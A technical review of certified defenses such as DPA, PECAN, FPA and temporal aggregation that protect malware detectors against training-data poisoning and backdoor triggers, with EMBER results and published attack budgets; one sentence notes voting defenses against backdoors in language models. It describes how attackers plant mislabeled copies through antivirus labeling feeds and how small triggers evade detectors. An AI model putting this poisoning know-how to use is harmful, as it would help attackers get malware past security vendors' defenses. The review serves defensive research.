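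A detector that is provably robust to evasion can still be poisoned. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* uses features that an attacker can only increase, such as the number of sections in a program, and a model whose malware score never falls when a feature rises. No permitted change can then turn a malicious verdict into a benign one, however the model was trained. But poisoned data could produce a model that meets this condition and still classifies the attacker's unmodified trojan as benign.

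Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, protect against some changes to both training files and scanned files by dividing the features, rather than the files, among the base classifiers. Each classifier sees every training file but only its own share of the features, so an altered feature can affect only one vote, whether the attacker alters it in the training files, the scanned file or both. On a table of weather data, the median certificate covered four altered features. The guarantee holds only for a fixed list of training files. A newly uploaded file would enter every base classifier's training data, so the proof does not cover the insertions that a public malware feed allows.

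## What if the attacker also changes the file being scanned?

DPA and bagging certify the verdict on one particular file against changes to the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also changes the scanned file by adding a trigger to the malware before releasing it. Either defense can still certify its verdict on the altered file, but that verdict may be wrong.

### Why a trigger escapes DPA

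Write *x* for a trojan and *x′* for the same trojan with a trigger added. Suppose DPA has trained on poisoned data *D′* and certifies its verdict on *x′* at a radius that covers the poisoning. The certificate proves that

*A*(*D′*, *x′*) = *A*(*D*, *x′*),

which means that clean training would have led to the same verdict on the altered file. The operator wants to know something else, namely whether the verdict equals *A*(*D*, *x*), the one that clean training would have given the unaltered trojan. DPA's proof never compares *x′* with *x*.

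A trigger can fool a detector that has never seen a poisoned file. With 3,000 parts, each base classifier learns from about 200 EMBER files and may depend heavily on a few features that happen to separate the malicious files from the benign ones. Suppose all the base classifiers are trained on clean data and 2,800 classify *x* as malicious. The trigger then changes features that most of them rely on, and 2,750 classify *x′* as benign. DPA certifies the benign verdict with a radius of 1,250. The certificate is valid, since no 1,250 insertions could change that verdict, but the attacker already has the verdict they wanted.

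### How PECAN combines two kinds of certificate

An evasion certificate covers the trigger but takes the trained model as given, so it has the opposite gap. Zhang and colleagues designed PECAN to close both gaps by attaching an evasion certificate to every base classifier in a DPA ensemble. It works in three steps:

1. The operator splits the training set by a hash and trains one neural network on each part, as in DPA.
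2. When a file arrives, a verification tool checks each network's vote. It tries to prove that the vote would stay the same if an attacker altered any *s* features of the file, where the operator has chosen *s* in advance. The vote counts as certified only if the proof succeeds.
3. PECAN counts the certified votes for the winning class (*N*₁), the certified votes for the runner-up (*N*₂) and the uncertified votes for either class (*N*₃).

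The certified radius is

*r* = ⌊ ( *N*₁ − *N*₂ − *N*₃ − *t* ) / 2 ⌋,

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If the expression in brackets is negative, PECAN abstains, because the trigger alone might change the verdict.

For malware, Zhang and colleagues used CROWN-IBP, a verification tool that works with ranges, as Antidote does for decision trees. It calculates how far *s* altered features could change the output of each neuron in the network's first layer, carries those ranges through the other layers, and certifies the vote if the final score cannot cross the threshold. The ranges can be wider than the true ones, so some votes stay uncertified even though no trigger could change them. Training also includes a penalty that keeps the ranges narrow.

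Suppose 2,900 of 3,000 networks call a trojan malicious and 100 call it benign. DPA's radius is 1,399. If the tool certifies all the benign votes but only 2,400 of the malicious ones, PECAN's radius is

⌊(2,400 − 100 − 500 − 1)/2⌋ = 899.

The 500 uncertified votes lower the radius by 500. Each one counts the same as one planted file, because the attacker might switch it with the trigger instead of with poison.

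The proof assumes that the attacker controls every uncertified vote. After *r* insertions or deletions, at most *r* networks have different training data, and the attacker could also control their votes. The remaining networks are unchanged and have certified votes, so they vote the same way on the altered file. The winner therefore keeps at least *N*₁ − *r* votes, and the runner-up gets at most *N*₂ + *N*₃ + *r*. The radius is the largest *r* for which the winner still wins under these bounds.

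With two classes, the radius depends only on *N*₁. To withstand 600 modified files, which count as 1,200 changes, PECAN needs 2,701 certified votes out of 3,000 for a malicious verdict and 2,700 for a benign one. DPA also needs nine in ten base classifiers to agree, but PECAN needs a separate proof for each vote it counts.

### Splitting the features instead of the files

Hammoudeh and Lowd's Feature Partition Aggregation (FPA) divides the features among the base classifiers and handles triggers without any verification tool. The radius is half the vote margin, as in DPA, but it counts altered features. A feature that the attacker alters in both the training files and the scanned file counts once.

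FPA puts no limit on how many training files the attacker alters. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network, where one compromised sensor can corrupt the same feature in every record. The base classifiers can also be boosted trees, which Hammoudeh and Lowd used on their tabular datasets.

Besides a fixed list of training files, the main guarantee requires unchanged labels, which makes it a poor match for a public malware feed.

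Varying the trigger also weakens FPA. If an attacker uses three triggers that each alter three different features, FPA's certificate has to cover nine features, even though no single file has more than three altered. PECAN has to cover only the three features altered in the scanned file, because its proof allows for any change to a poisoned training file.

A single edit to a program can change many features at once. Adding a section to a Windows executable, for example, changes its section count, its size and many of its byte counts, and these features could be spread over most of the base classifiers. An operator could reduce the damage by assigning features that tend to change together to the same classifier, because the proof depends on the number of affected classifiers rather than the number of changed features.

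### The backdoor experiment on EMBER

Zhang and colleagues tested these defenses against the explanation-guided attack by Severi and colleagues, which assumes the attacker can alter harmless training files but cannot choose their labels. Zhang's team poisoned 600 of EMBER's 600,000 training files (0.1%) with a trigger that altered up to three of the 2,351 features, then added the same trigger to the malware in the test set.

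DPA and PECAN used 3,000 parts and had to certify each verdict against 600 modified files. FPA used eight groups of features and had to certify against three altered features. The table gives percentages of the test files. The paper reports "missed" malware as the attack success rate.

| Defense | Triggered malware missed | Triggered malware flagged | Triggered malware, abstained | Clean files correct | Clean files, abstained |
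|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.16 | 32.84 | – | 98.37 | – |
| Isolation Forest | 28.74 | 71.26 | – | 94.16 | – |
| HDBSCAN | 63.47 | 36.53 | – | 98.11 | – |
| Spectral Signatures | 67.07 | 32.93 | – | 98.11 | – |
| MDR | 63.56 | 36.44 | – | 98.27 | – |
| Friendly Noise | 58.76 | 41.24 | – | 95.09 | – |
| Evasion certificate only | 6.64 | 28.87 | 64.49 | 62.04 | 32.27 |
| FPA | 0.72 | 34.28 | 65.00 | 76.41 | 23.38 |
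| DPA | 33.91 | 41.89 | 24.20 | 79.06 | 5.20 |
| PECAN | 2.19 | 29.46 | 68.35 | 42.44 | 56.42 |
| PECAN without abstention | 25.47 | 74.53 | – | 89.15 | – |

The first four defenses after "None" are filters that try to remove poisoned files before training, and they mostly failed to find them. MDR, a filter built for malware data, removed 647 files, none of them poisoned. Spectral Signatures removed 5,000 files, including 134 of the 600 poisoned ones. HDBSCAN, a clustering method, removed 204 poisoned files but also 122,119 clean ones.

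Isolation Forest did best, although it caught only 146 poisoned files and discarded 73,815 clean ones. The standard error is almost nine percentage points for its result and about 11 for the result without any defense, so the differences among the weaker filters are probably noise.

### Would the missed malware have escaped DPA anyway?

DPA missed 33.91% of the triggered malware, and each of those benign verdicts had a certificate covering up to 600 modified training files, exactly the number the attacker had modified. If training was repeatable and no preprocessing step linked the parts of the training data, DPA's theorem implies that an ensemble trained on the clean data would also have labeled these triggered files benign, so the attacker didn't need to poison the training data to evade detection with them.

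The same conclusion follows from the vote counts, without the theorem. A benign verdict with this certificate needs at least 2,700 of the 3,000 votes. The 600 poisoned files can have entered the training data of at most 600 base classifiers, so each of these pieces of malware received benign votes from at least 2,100 classifiers trained without any poisoned files.

The trigger may not have caused every miss. Zhang and colleagues define attack success as a wrong verdict on a file that the detector classified correctly before the trigger was added. However, the percentages for missed, flagged and abstained add up to 100 in every row, so the figures seem to include malware that the detector would have missed without the trigger.

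DPA may miss a lot of malware even without a trigger. Its certified verdicts were wrong on 15.74% of the clean test files. Half of the clean test files are malware, so if the errors fell equally on malware and benign files, DPA would miss about 16% of the malware. If every error were a missed malware file, it would miss about 31%, nearly as much as with the trigger.

The trigger still reduced certified detection of malware. DPA made correct, certified predictions on 79.06% of the clean test files. Even if these included every benign file, they must also have included at least 58% of the malware. With the trigger, DPA flagged only 41.89% of the malware with a certificate, a drop of at least 16 percentage points. Some of those files became certified misses and others became abstentions, but the published figures don't separate the two.

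So DPA's guarantee held, but the attacker could have evaded the detector without poisoning the training data. The weakness is much less visible on simpler data. In a test on MNIST with small patches as triggers, DPA gave a certified wrong verdict on only 0.46% of the triggered images, the same as PECAN.

### What PECAN's 2.19% means

PECAN appears to have cut the attack success rate from 67.16% to 2.19%. Because the attack stayed within both limits, PECAN's theorem for suspect training data guarantees that a model trained on clean data would have classified the unaltered malware the same way. The remaining 2.19% are therefore ordinary mistakes that the attack did not cause, and the same reasoning applies to FPA's 0.72%.

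This is a real guarantee, but most of the improvement comes from abstaining. PECAN flagged 29.46% of the triggered malware with a certificate, slightly less than the 32.84% that the undefended network flagged. The undefended network passed the rest as benign, while PECAN abstained on 68.35% of the triggered malware and notified the operator that it could not certify a verdict.

When Zhang and colleagues had PECAN output a verdict even without a certificate, it flagged 74.53% of the triggered malware. About two-thirds of the verdicts it had withheld on triggered malware were therefore correct, as were about 83% of those it had withheld on clean files. Used this way, PECAN did about as well as Isolation Forest. It missed 25.47% of the triggered malware, compared with 28.74% for Isolation Forest, a difference well within the uncertainty of the Isolation Forest result.

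The row for the evasion certificate alone comes from a single network trained on the whole poisoned dataset. A certified benign verdict there means that this network would also have classified the malware as benign without its trigger. It doesn't show whether poisoning caused that error, which is what partitioning is used to determine.

FPA beat PECAN on every measure in this test. The test suits FPA because the attack altered the same three features in existing files and left the labels alone. With eight classifiers, a malicious verdict can withstand three altered features only if all eight agree, yet FPA still certified 76.41% of the clean files correctly. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the attack with three different triggers and adjusted FPA to cover nine features. In that test, FPA flagged only 13.07% of the triggered malware and abstained on 86.65%, while PECAN flagged 36.74%.

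### How much each altered feature costs

Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack with triggers of one and two features. All the figures below are for 600 poisoned files and 3,000 parts.

| Features altered | No defense, triggered malware missed | DPA, triggered malware missed | PECAN, triggered malware flagged | PECAN, clean files correct | PECAN, clean files abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
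| 1 | 15.75% | 25.15% | 49.44% | 72.55% | 22.51% |
| 2 | 44.26% | 33.87% | 35.27% | 66.36% | 29.45% |
| 3 | 67.16% | 33.91% | 29.46% | 42.44% | 56.42% |

When the attacker alters one feature, PECAN's certified accuracy on clean files is about four points below DPA's 76.68% in the same test. PECAN's accuracy falls by 24 points when the number of altered features rises from two to three. The networks trained for a different number of epochs in each test, so the extra feature may not explain the whole drop.

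Three features is a small allowance compared with the triggers of four to 128 features that Severi and colleagues used. Even when they restricted the attacker to changes that their tool could make to working Windows programs, the attacker could still use 17 features. PECAN has no published EMBER results for triggers that large, and the trend in the table isn't encouraging. The side effects of editing a real program also count towards the limit, so a certificate for three features may cover few practical edits.

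### PECAN and BagFlip on the same task

Zhang and colleagues also compared PECAN with BagFlip on attacks that alter one feature per file. When the attacker can also change the scanned file, BagFlip adds noise to that file as well as to the training data. PECAN certified more EMBER files at every attack size, but its curves end at attacks that poison less than 0.02% of the training set.

That limit comes mainly from the number of parts. Zhang and colleagues used only 200 or 400 parts for PECAN, to match BagFlip's accuracy when there is no attack. Even if all 200 networks agree, the radius is at most 100 changes, or 50 modified files (0.008%). With 400 networks, the limit is 100 modified files (0.017%). The 3,000-part ensemble in the table above certified 72.55% of clean files against 600 modified files.

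BagFlip did far worse. In their earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues reported a backdoor radius of almost zero on EMBER, and their plot stops at about 0.004% of the training set, or 24 files. They used bags of 3,000 files and 5% noise. Bags of that size would limit even plain bagging to about 139 modified files, and the noise on the scanned file makes certification much harder.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose nobody has poisoned the training data and the attacker alters one two-valued feature of the scanned file. With 5% noise, BagFlip's classifiers see the original value 95% of the time when the file is unaltered, but only 5% of the time when it is altered. If a share *p* of the votes on the unaltered file goes to the winner, the worst case leaves the winner with

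0.05 + 19 × (*p* − 0.95)

of the votes on the altered file. This exceeds one half only if *p* is above 97.4%. After the correction for sampling error, that takes about 998 of 1,000 votes, before the certificate covers a single poisoned file.

More noise would lower the requirement. At 20% noise, *p* has to exceed only 87.5%, and BagFlip certified useful radii on MNIST at that level. It also worked on Contagio, the small PDF dataset, with 10% noise and bags of 30 files. On EMBER, Zhang and colleagues found that noise above 5% reduced accuracy too much. PECAN avoids this problem because it adds no noise to the data.

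### Later work and an untested combination

As of late 2026, no later certified backdoor defense appears to have published results on malware data. The newer methods come from work on images or on training in general.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines DPA with random noise on the scanned file. Its theorem bounds the combined effect of the poison and the change to the file, using the share of parts that the poison can reach and a standard bound for the noise. Suppose the winning label has 95% of the votes averaged over the noise, the poison can reach 300 of 3,000 parts, and the attacker's change to the file is half as large as the noise's standard deviation. The poison alone could lower the label's share to 85%, and the poison and the change together could lower it to about 78%. That is still a majority,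 so the verdict would not change.

Unlike PECAN, this method doesn't have to count a base classifier as lost when it cannot prove that the classifier's vote is stable. But it measures changes to the file by their overall numerical size, which suits pixels much better than a vector that lists a program's size in bytes next to its number of sections. The experiments used only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* analyses ordinary training instead of splitting the data. It says that partitioning methods cannot reason about backdoors, which is true of DPA but not of PECAN. It describes the two approaches as complementary. Combining them might mean that PECAN no longer loses a network's vote after a single insertion.

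For malware, a simpler improvement may be to use detectors that are certifiably robust by design as the base classifiers. No permitted change can lower these detectors' malware scores, so no trigger made of such changes can push them towards a benign verdict. In a PECAN ensemble of these detectors, every malicious vote would automatically be certified against permitted triggers of any size, so the radius of a malicious verdict would be as large as DPA's. Nobody appears to have tried this combination, and it is unknown how accurate such detectors would be when each trains on only a few hundred files.

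## Do the certified numbers reach the poisoning rates of real malware attacks?

Certified results on EMBER are useful only up to about 0.25% of the training set, or 1,500 poisoned files. Attacks on one chosen file have succeeded with between five and about 100 planted files, so a certificate could cover them. Backdoor attacks meant to work for many pieces of malware have mostly poisoned 1% of the training set or more, which is above that limit.

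### How many files published attacks use

Severi and colleagues poisoned 6,000 of EMBER's 600,000 training files (1%) in their main experiments. A gradient-boosted model trained on this set caught fewer than 3% of the malware files that carried an eight-feature trigger. A model trained on clean data had caught all of these files before the trigger was added. With 1,500 poisoned files (0.25%), the gradient-boosted model still caught fewer than half. The attack was less effective against a neural network, where its success depended more on the size of the trigger than on the number of poisoned files.

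Those results assume that the attacker can change any feature. An attacker limited to the 17 features that the researchers' tool could change in working programs needed 12,000 files (2%) to do about as much damage. An attacker who also had no access to the detector or to 80% of its training data lowered accuracy on triggered malware by only about 11% with 6,000 files and about 40% with 24,000 (4%).

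*Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack meant to hide one piece of malware while the detector still catches the rest of its family, which makes the attack harder to notice. For the attack to succeed completely, poison had to make up just under 4% of the training set in the best case and 7.5% on average, or roughly 24,000 and 45,000 files in a training set of EMBER's size.

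Attackers can succeed with far fewer poisoned apps when they get false labels into the data. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) studied Android detectors trained on about 32,900 apps, including harmless apps that antivirus engines had been tricked into labeling malicious. Five mislabeled variants of TikTok (0.015% of the training set) made three detectors block the real TikTok app at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attack was less reliable at a rate of 0.1%, where 10 to 50 variants succeeded up to half the time against boosted trees and less often against the other two detectors.

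Lan and his co-authors also tried to make the detectors worse in general by mislabelling 328 randomly chosen apps (1%). At an FPR of 0.1%, a neural network's detection rate fell from 54.9% to 43.3%. The rate for boosted trees fell only from 85.2% to 83.9%, which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

Each of these poisoning rates limits how large DPA's parts can be. Even if every base classifier agrees, DPA needs at least 2*r* parts to certify *r* insertions, so at a poisoning rate *q* the parts can hold at most 1/(2*q*) files each.

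| Attack | Poisoned files | Poisoning rate | Result | Largest parts DPA could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues, one app | 5 | 0.015% | Three detectors block the app at 1% FPR | about 3,300 files |
| Yang and colleagues, one target | about 100 | 0.06% | 92.08% of targets misclassified | about 840 |
| Severi's backdoor as Zhang and colleagues ran it | 600 | 0.1% | 67.16% of triggered malware missed | 250 |
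| Severi and colleagues, boosted trees | 1,500 | 0.25% | Over half of triggered malware missed | 200 |
| Lan and colleagues, general damage | 328 | 1% | Neural network's detection rate falls by 12 points | 50 |
| Severi and colleagues, boosted trees | 6,000 | 1% | Over 97% of triggered malware missed | 50 |
| Shapira and colleagues, best case | about 24,000 | 4% | Target always missed | 12 |

(The third row's limit is 250 because Zhang's team modified existing files, and each modification counts as two changes.)

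DPA's base classifiers learned something useful from partitions of 200 EMBER files each, so the poisoning rates of the first two attacks are well within the range it could certify. The third is feasible if the defense also handles the trigger. The fourth would need every base classifier to agree. The others would need partitions of 50 files or fewer, and nobody has published EMBER results for partitions that small.

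Researchers set every rate in the table by choosing how much of their own training data to poison. Those rates were enough in their experiments, but a more efficient attack might need less.

The percentages may also be misleading for larger training sets. A targeted attack works by surrounding one file with mislabelled near-copies, and adding unrelated software to the training set may not weaken their effect much. If about 100 copies are enough among 170,000 training files, they might still be enough among 170 million, where they would make up only 0.00006%. If the number of copies needed did stay the same, the defender would benefit, because a larger training set can be split into more parts, and DPA's radius grows with the number of parts.

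### How many files an outsider can plant

No one appears to have published a measurement of how many files one outsider can get into a vendor's training set. Severi and colleagues estimate that vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, so a poisoning rate of 1% could mean a million files or more. Shapira and colleagues concede that an attacker who uploads files directly would need a few million for complete success. They suggest that a well-resourced attacker could instead hide the trigger in a widely used code library, so that other developers' software would carry it into the feeds.

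It is possible to upload thousands of files to VirusTotal. As a control, Lan and colleagues submitted 20,284 harmless repackaged apps, more than 13 times the maximum number of insertions that DPA with 3,000 parts can certify against. No engine flagged any of them. The researchers also submitted 160 apps altered to attract false labels, and about 13 of 62 engines flagged each one as malicious. They then asked VirusTotal to delete the 160 apps and simulated the poisoning on their own computers.

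Uploading a file does not guarantee that it enters a training set. Vendors choose which files to take from a feed, and they may remove duplicates, wait for labels to settle or ignore unknown sources. Nobody outside the vendors knows what share of an unknown user's uploads reaches the training set.

An attacker also has to get the uploaded files mislabeled, and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* treats how often this succeeds as a separate variable. Its experiments add malware designed to fool one classifier, label it with a second, independent classifier, and vary the share that fools both. If that share is 30%, 1,000 uploads produce 300 false labels, and the other 700 files are correctly labeled and help train the detector.

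A certificate counts every inserted file, even the correctly labelled ones. The same experiments delete existing files to keep the two classes balanced. If a vendor did that, each upload would cause one insertion and one deletion, so a radius of 1,200 would cover only 600 uploads. Even 600 assumes that the upload doesn't affect which other files the vendor deletes.

### Poisoning through antivirus labels

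Yang and colleagues ran the largest recent test of a trigger-less attack on Windows detectors and also tested DPA against it. They collected 241,070 files, half of them malicious, and used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Thirteen antivirus engines supplied the labels for the poisoned files. The attack targeted eight detectors, whose inputs included EMBER-style features, raw bytes, program instructions, call graphs and images made from a file's bytes.

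The attack had 60 targets, 30 malicious and 30 benign, all of which the clean detectors classified correctly. For each target, Yang's team added between 5 and 100 slightly altered copies to the training set, with the engines' incorrect labels. They ran the test once with labels from Microsoft Defender alone and once with labels from all 13 engines, counting a file as benign only if no engine flagged it. The success rates are averages over the eight detectors.

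| Copies per target | Rate per target | Rate for all 60 targets | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 79.79% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 90.63% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 94.79% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 97.92% | 92.08% |

The study's headline result is 92.08% success at a poisoning rate of 0.06% per target. However, the detectors trained on the copies for all 60 targets at once, about 6,000 files. Tests with one target at a time support the 0.06% figure. The targets were a well-known piece of ransomware and a component of a commercial antivirus product, and with 100 copies all eight detectors misclassified each of them.

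When there was little poison, some detectors misclassified far more targets than others. With five copies per target and labels from 13 engines, one image-based detector misclassified 85% of the targets and another only 23%.

The labels are the least certain part of the result. Yang and colleagues sent 30 altered benign files and 30 altered malware files to VirusTotal, which uses about 70 engines. Average detections rose from 0 to 25.9 for the benign files, enough for most dataset builders to label them malicious. They fell from 52.4 to 29.4 for the malware, which builders would still label malicious. It therefore looks practical to get a harmless program blocked by a detector trained on VirusTotal labels, but getting malware through worked only with the smaller set of engines.

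The study also assumes that all the copies reach the training set. It advises dataset builders to record where each file came from, limit the number or weight of very similar files, and check more carefully when engines disagree or a label changes suddenly. Limiting similar files would weaken an attack that relies on 100 near-copies, but a limit applied across the whole training set can void a DPA certificate, as other forms of near-duplicate removal do.

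Five filters did little to stop the attacks. Each removed the most suspicious 5% of files in each class, more files than the attackers had planted, but the attacks' average success rate stayed between 82.14% and 93.13%.

### Why five parts were too few for DPA

Against DPA, the attack still succeeded 86.38% of the time using labels from 13 engines and 88.88% using Defender's labels. (The individual results for Defender's labels average about 90.4%, so the study may have a small arithmetic error.) Yang and colleagues split the training data into only five parts, so these results don't necessarily show that certified defenses fail.

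Even if all five base classifiers agree, DPA can certify a verdict against at most two insertions. The attack made about 100 per target, more than any certificate covered, so the result does not contradict the theorem.

Splitting the training data into five parts also does not dilute the poison. A hash spreads 100 copies evenly, so each part of about 33,750 files receives about 20 of them, and the poisoning rate stays at 0.06%. All five base classifiers therefore train on data much like what fooled the undefended detector, so a vote among them corrects little.

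It is also unclear whether the published success rates describe the vote. With 60 targets and one verdict per target, a detector's success rate must be a multiple of one sixtieth, or 1.67%. The results for DPA include 99.67%, which is 299 out of 300. Yang and colleagues say they averaged over five subsets, so they may have averaged the five base classifiers' separate results.

The conclusion would be the same either way. If the vote is right about a target, the attack has fooled at most two of the five classifiers, so its success rate on that target is at most 40%. For the average to reach 86.38%, the vote must be wrong on at least 77% of the targets.

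A fair test would use far more parts. Certifying against 100 insertions requires a margin of at least 200 votes, so DPA would need at least 200 parts even if every base classifier agreed. With 1,000 parts of about 169 files, only about 60% of the base classifiers would need to agree. On EMBER, with parts of about 200 files, DPA gave correct verdicts with 90% agreement on 79.06% of test files. A similar ensemble of EMBER-style detectors could therefore probably certify most of the 60 targets against their own 100 copies. Detectors that learn from raw bytes or images may need more data per part.

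Covering the copies for all 60 targets at once is much harder. A certificate must allow for any planted file affecting any verdict, so 6,000 insertions require a margin of 12,000 votes. The training data would have to be split into at least 12,000 parts of about 14 files each, which is far too few to train a malware detector.

The vote might still be correct without a certificate. With 1,000 parts, the 100 copies of one target would reach only about 95 of them. The other 5,900 planted files resemble other programs and would probably have little effect on that target's verdict, but DPA cannot certify this.

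### Beyond the certified radius

Splitting the data can reduce the damage from an attack that is too large to certify, as long as many parts stay clean. If *m* planted files land at random in *k* parts, the share of parts they reach is

1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*m*.

With 3,000 parts, 600 planted files reach 18% of the parts, 1,500 reach 39% and 6,000 reach 86%. With 6,000 planted files, an average part of 200 EMBER files contains about two of them. Nobody appears to have tested whether two examples are enough to teach a small model a backdoor.

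PECAN gives some evidence about uncertified votes. When Zhang and colleagues did not let it abstain, the attack success rate against it was 25.47%. However, they poisoned only 600 files, so most of the 3,000 networks had no files with the trigger in their training data. The result doesn't show what would happen with 6,000 poisoned files.

The kind of attack matters as well as its size. In the tests on tree ensembles, votes were much more robust to random label flips than to carefully chosen ones.

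Other defenses use ensembles to clean the training data. One of them, nested training, builds many models on different subsets of the data and uses them to find suspicious samples. According to *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, which reviews earlier tests on network traffic and malware, nested training takes a lot of computation and makes the final detector less accurate.

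An operator can also repair a detector after training. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) identifies the neurons that respond unusually to a backdoor and retrains the network to suppress them, using clean data equal to about 1% of the training set. The paper reports that this cut attack success from 100% to almost zero for two malware backdoors. The repair has no proof of robustness, but an operator could apply it to every base classifier in a DPA ensemble. The ensemble's certificate would remain valid if the clean data contained no poison and the repair were repeatable.

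Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, found that training separate models on parts of the data and having them vote cut the success rate of backdoor attacks on language models from 40–48% to below 6%.

### Counting sources instead of files

A certificate that covers a fixed number of poisoned files favors the attacker, who can make another variant of a file with almost no effort. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) makes this objection to certified defenses in general. An attacker who can post 100 poisoned samples can often post 10,000, so a limit on the number may give little protection.

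Gosch and colleagues prove that DPA's poisoning budget can be measured in any kind of object, not just files, as long as the partition an object is assigned to depends only on that object and on data the operator trusts. They applied this to links and labels in networks of papers. For malware, the budget could be measured in submitter accounts.

If the operator hashes account names instead of files, everything from one account goes into the same part. An attacker with one account can then affect only one base classifier, even by planting a million files. If 2,700 of 3,000 classifiers classify a file as benign, the verdict is safe against any 1,200 dishonest accounts. The 6,000 files in Yang and colleagues' attack would count as only one of those accounts if they all came from a single account.

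When several accounts upload the same file, the operator should keep a copy in each account's part, so that no account can change what another contributes. If the file went only to the part of the account that sent it first, an attacker could upload common programs early and keep them out of many honest accounts' parts. One dishonest account would then affect many parts.

Accounts are easy to create, though, and Wang and Feizi warn that one attacker can pose as many users. The certificate is useful only if something limits the number of accounts, such as a fee, an identity check or a long waiting period. An operator might also treat all new accounts as one source until they build up a history.

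Code signing could provide an identity that costs more to obtain, at least for Windows programs, whose signers normally buy a certificate from a company that checks who they are. It wouldn't help on Android, where developers can sign apps with certificates they make themselves, as Lan and colleagues did with their altered apps. Much malware is also unsigned, and putting every unsigned file in one part would leave the other base classifiers with very little malware to learn from.

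The operator could hash signed files by signer and unsigned files one by one. The radius would then cover any mixture of dishonest signers and poisoned unsigned files totaling at most *r*. Gosch and colleagues similarly add the number of altered links to the number of altered labels. This would make poisoning with signed files harder, but poisoning with unsigned files would be as easy as before.

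Grouping by source also makes the base classifiers less accurate. Dividing files by hash gives every part a similar mixture of software, but dividing them by source may not, because some submitters send millions of files, others send one, and a submitter may specialise in one kind. If a malware family reaches the vendor through a single account, only one classifier trains on it, and the other 2,999 can detect it only by its resemblance to files they trained on. No published experiment appears to have measured how much this would reduce accuracy.

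Shapira and colleagues' idea of hiding a trigger in a code library would defeat this approach too. The poisoned files would then come from honest developers with genuine accounts and signatures, so one attacker could affect a very large number of sources.

### Limiting when the attacker could act

Wang and Feizi propose measuring an attack by time. An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is the time between its first and last poisoned samples. A certificate based on these measures holds for any number of poisoned files, as long as the attacker was active only within the stated period.

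The defense, temporal aggregation, trains one base classifier on each month's data and takes a vote among the most recent ones. An attack that began three months ago can affect only the last three classifiers. The calculation is similar to DPA's, except that it also depends on which classifiers cast which votes.

For example, suppose 20 of 24 monthly classifiers call a file malicious and four call it benign. The verdict has to survive even if every classifier in the affected months switches to benign:

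- If the four benign votes come from the oldest classifiers, the verdict is safe against attacks that began up to seven months ago. Without the last seven votes, the count is 13 to 4, and seven extra benign votes make it 13 to 11.
- If the four benign votes come from the newest classifiers, the verdict is safe for up to 11 months. The four are among the votes that the proof already gives to the attacker, so they cost nothing extra.

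Training each classifier on several months of data weakens the guarantee against short attacks. If each classifier uses the latest three months, one month of poisoned data affects three classifiers instead of one.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines in 41 categories. A vote among 24 monthly classifiers certified a sizable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The vote was only slightly less accurate than a single model trained on the latest month, which scored 54.09%. The method requires little extra training, because the operator trains one new classifier a month and keeps the old ones.

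The method depends on dates that the attacker cannot fake. A malware-detection vendor would have to use the day it first received a file, since anyone can change the creation date written inside a program.

This method probably suits malware less well than headlines. A trojan family that first appeared three months ago would be in the training data of only three of the 24 classifiers. If the others don't recognise it, the vote wrongly labels it benign, and that label is certified against any attack that began in the past 12 months.

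The headlines show a milder form of this problem. For world news, a model trained on the latest month had 59.00% accuracy, but one trained on the latest 12 months had only 25.56%. Travel stories changed less from month to month, and the extra data raised accuracy from 52.30% to 62.26%.

An attacker can also defeat the guarantee by poisoning the feed slowly for two years, longer than the period it covers. But the certificate still holds if other people poisoned the feed before that period. Their poison counts as part of the starting data, and the proof shows that an attacker who arrived recently has not changed the verdict.

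### How poison accumulates over retrainings

Most certificates apply to a single training run, but a vendor retrains repeatedly and usually keeps its old files, so the radius has to cover all the poison still in the archive, including files planted years ago. An attacker who plants 50 files a month reaches a radius of 1,200 in two years without doing anything conspicuous.

Whether the certified radius grows as fast as the poisoning depends on how the operator divides the growing archive. Suppose the feed adds 25,000 files a month, so that after two years the archive is the size of EMBER's training set. If the operator keeps parts at 200 files, each month adds 125 parts. With nine in ten base classifiers agreeing, the radius grows by 50 a month, which matches the attacker's 50 files. The radius therefore covers all the poisoned files if the attacker's share of incoming files stays below 0.2%,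 but falls short from the first month if the share stays above that.

The drawback is that the detector grows by 125 models a month, and every model has to vote on every scanned file. If the operator instead stops at 3,000 parts and lets them get larger, the base classifiers should become more accurate, but the radius cannot exceed 1,500, a limit the same attacker passes after 30 months.

Dropping old files from the archive removes old poison, but it removes clean files too, so the poisoning rate doesn't fall if the attacker keeps uploading at the same pace.

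Wang and Feizi point out that an operator can limit both time and the number of files. For example, the operator could give each month its own 125 parts and assign that month's files to them by hash. After two years there would again be 3,000 parts, and a benign verdict with 2,700 votes would withstand 1,200 insertions, whenever they occurred. It would also withstand unlimited poisoning in any nine months, since nine months of data fill only 1,125 parts. But each base classifier would train on software from a single month, so new malware would cause the same trouble as in temporal aggregation.

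Keeping each month's parts separate would also simplify cleanup, because a vendor that discovers a planted file or corrects a false label would have to retrain only the one base classifier that used that file. Each planted file the vendor deletes also leaves one fewer for the certificate to cover.

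## What does the guarantee cost at the false-positive rates detectors run at?

The EMBER results for DPA and bagging come from detectors that follow the majority vote of their base classifiers. A vendor would instead choose a threshold that keeps false alarms rare. Raising the threshold increases the amount of poisoning that benign verdicts are guaranteed to withstand and reduces it for malicious verdicts.

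### How few false alarms operators accept

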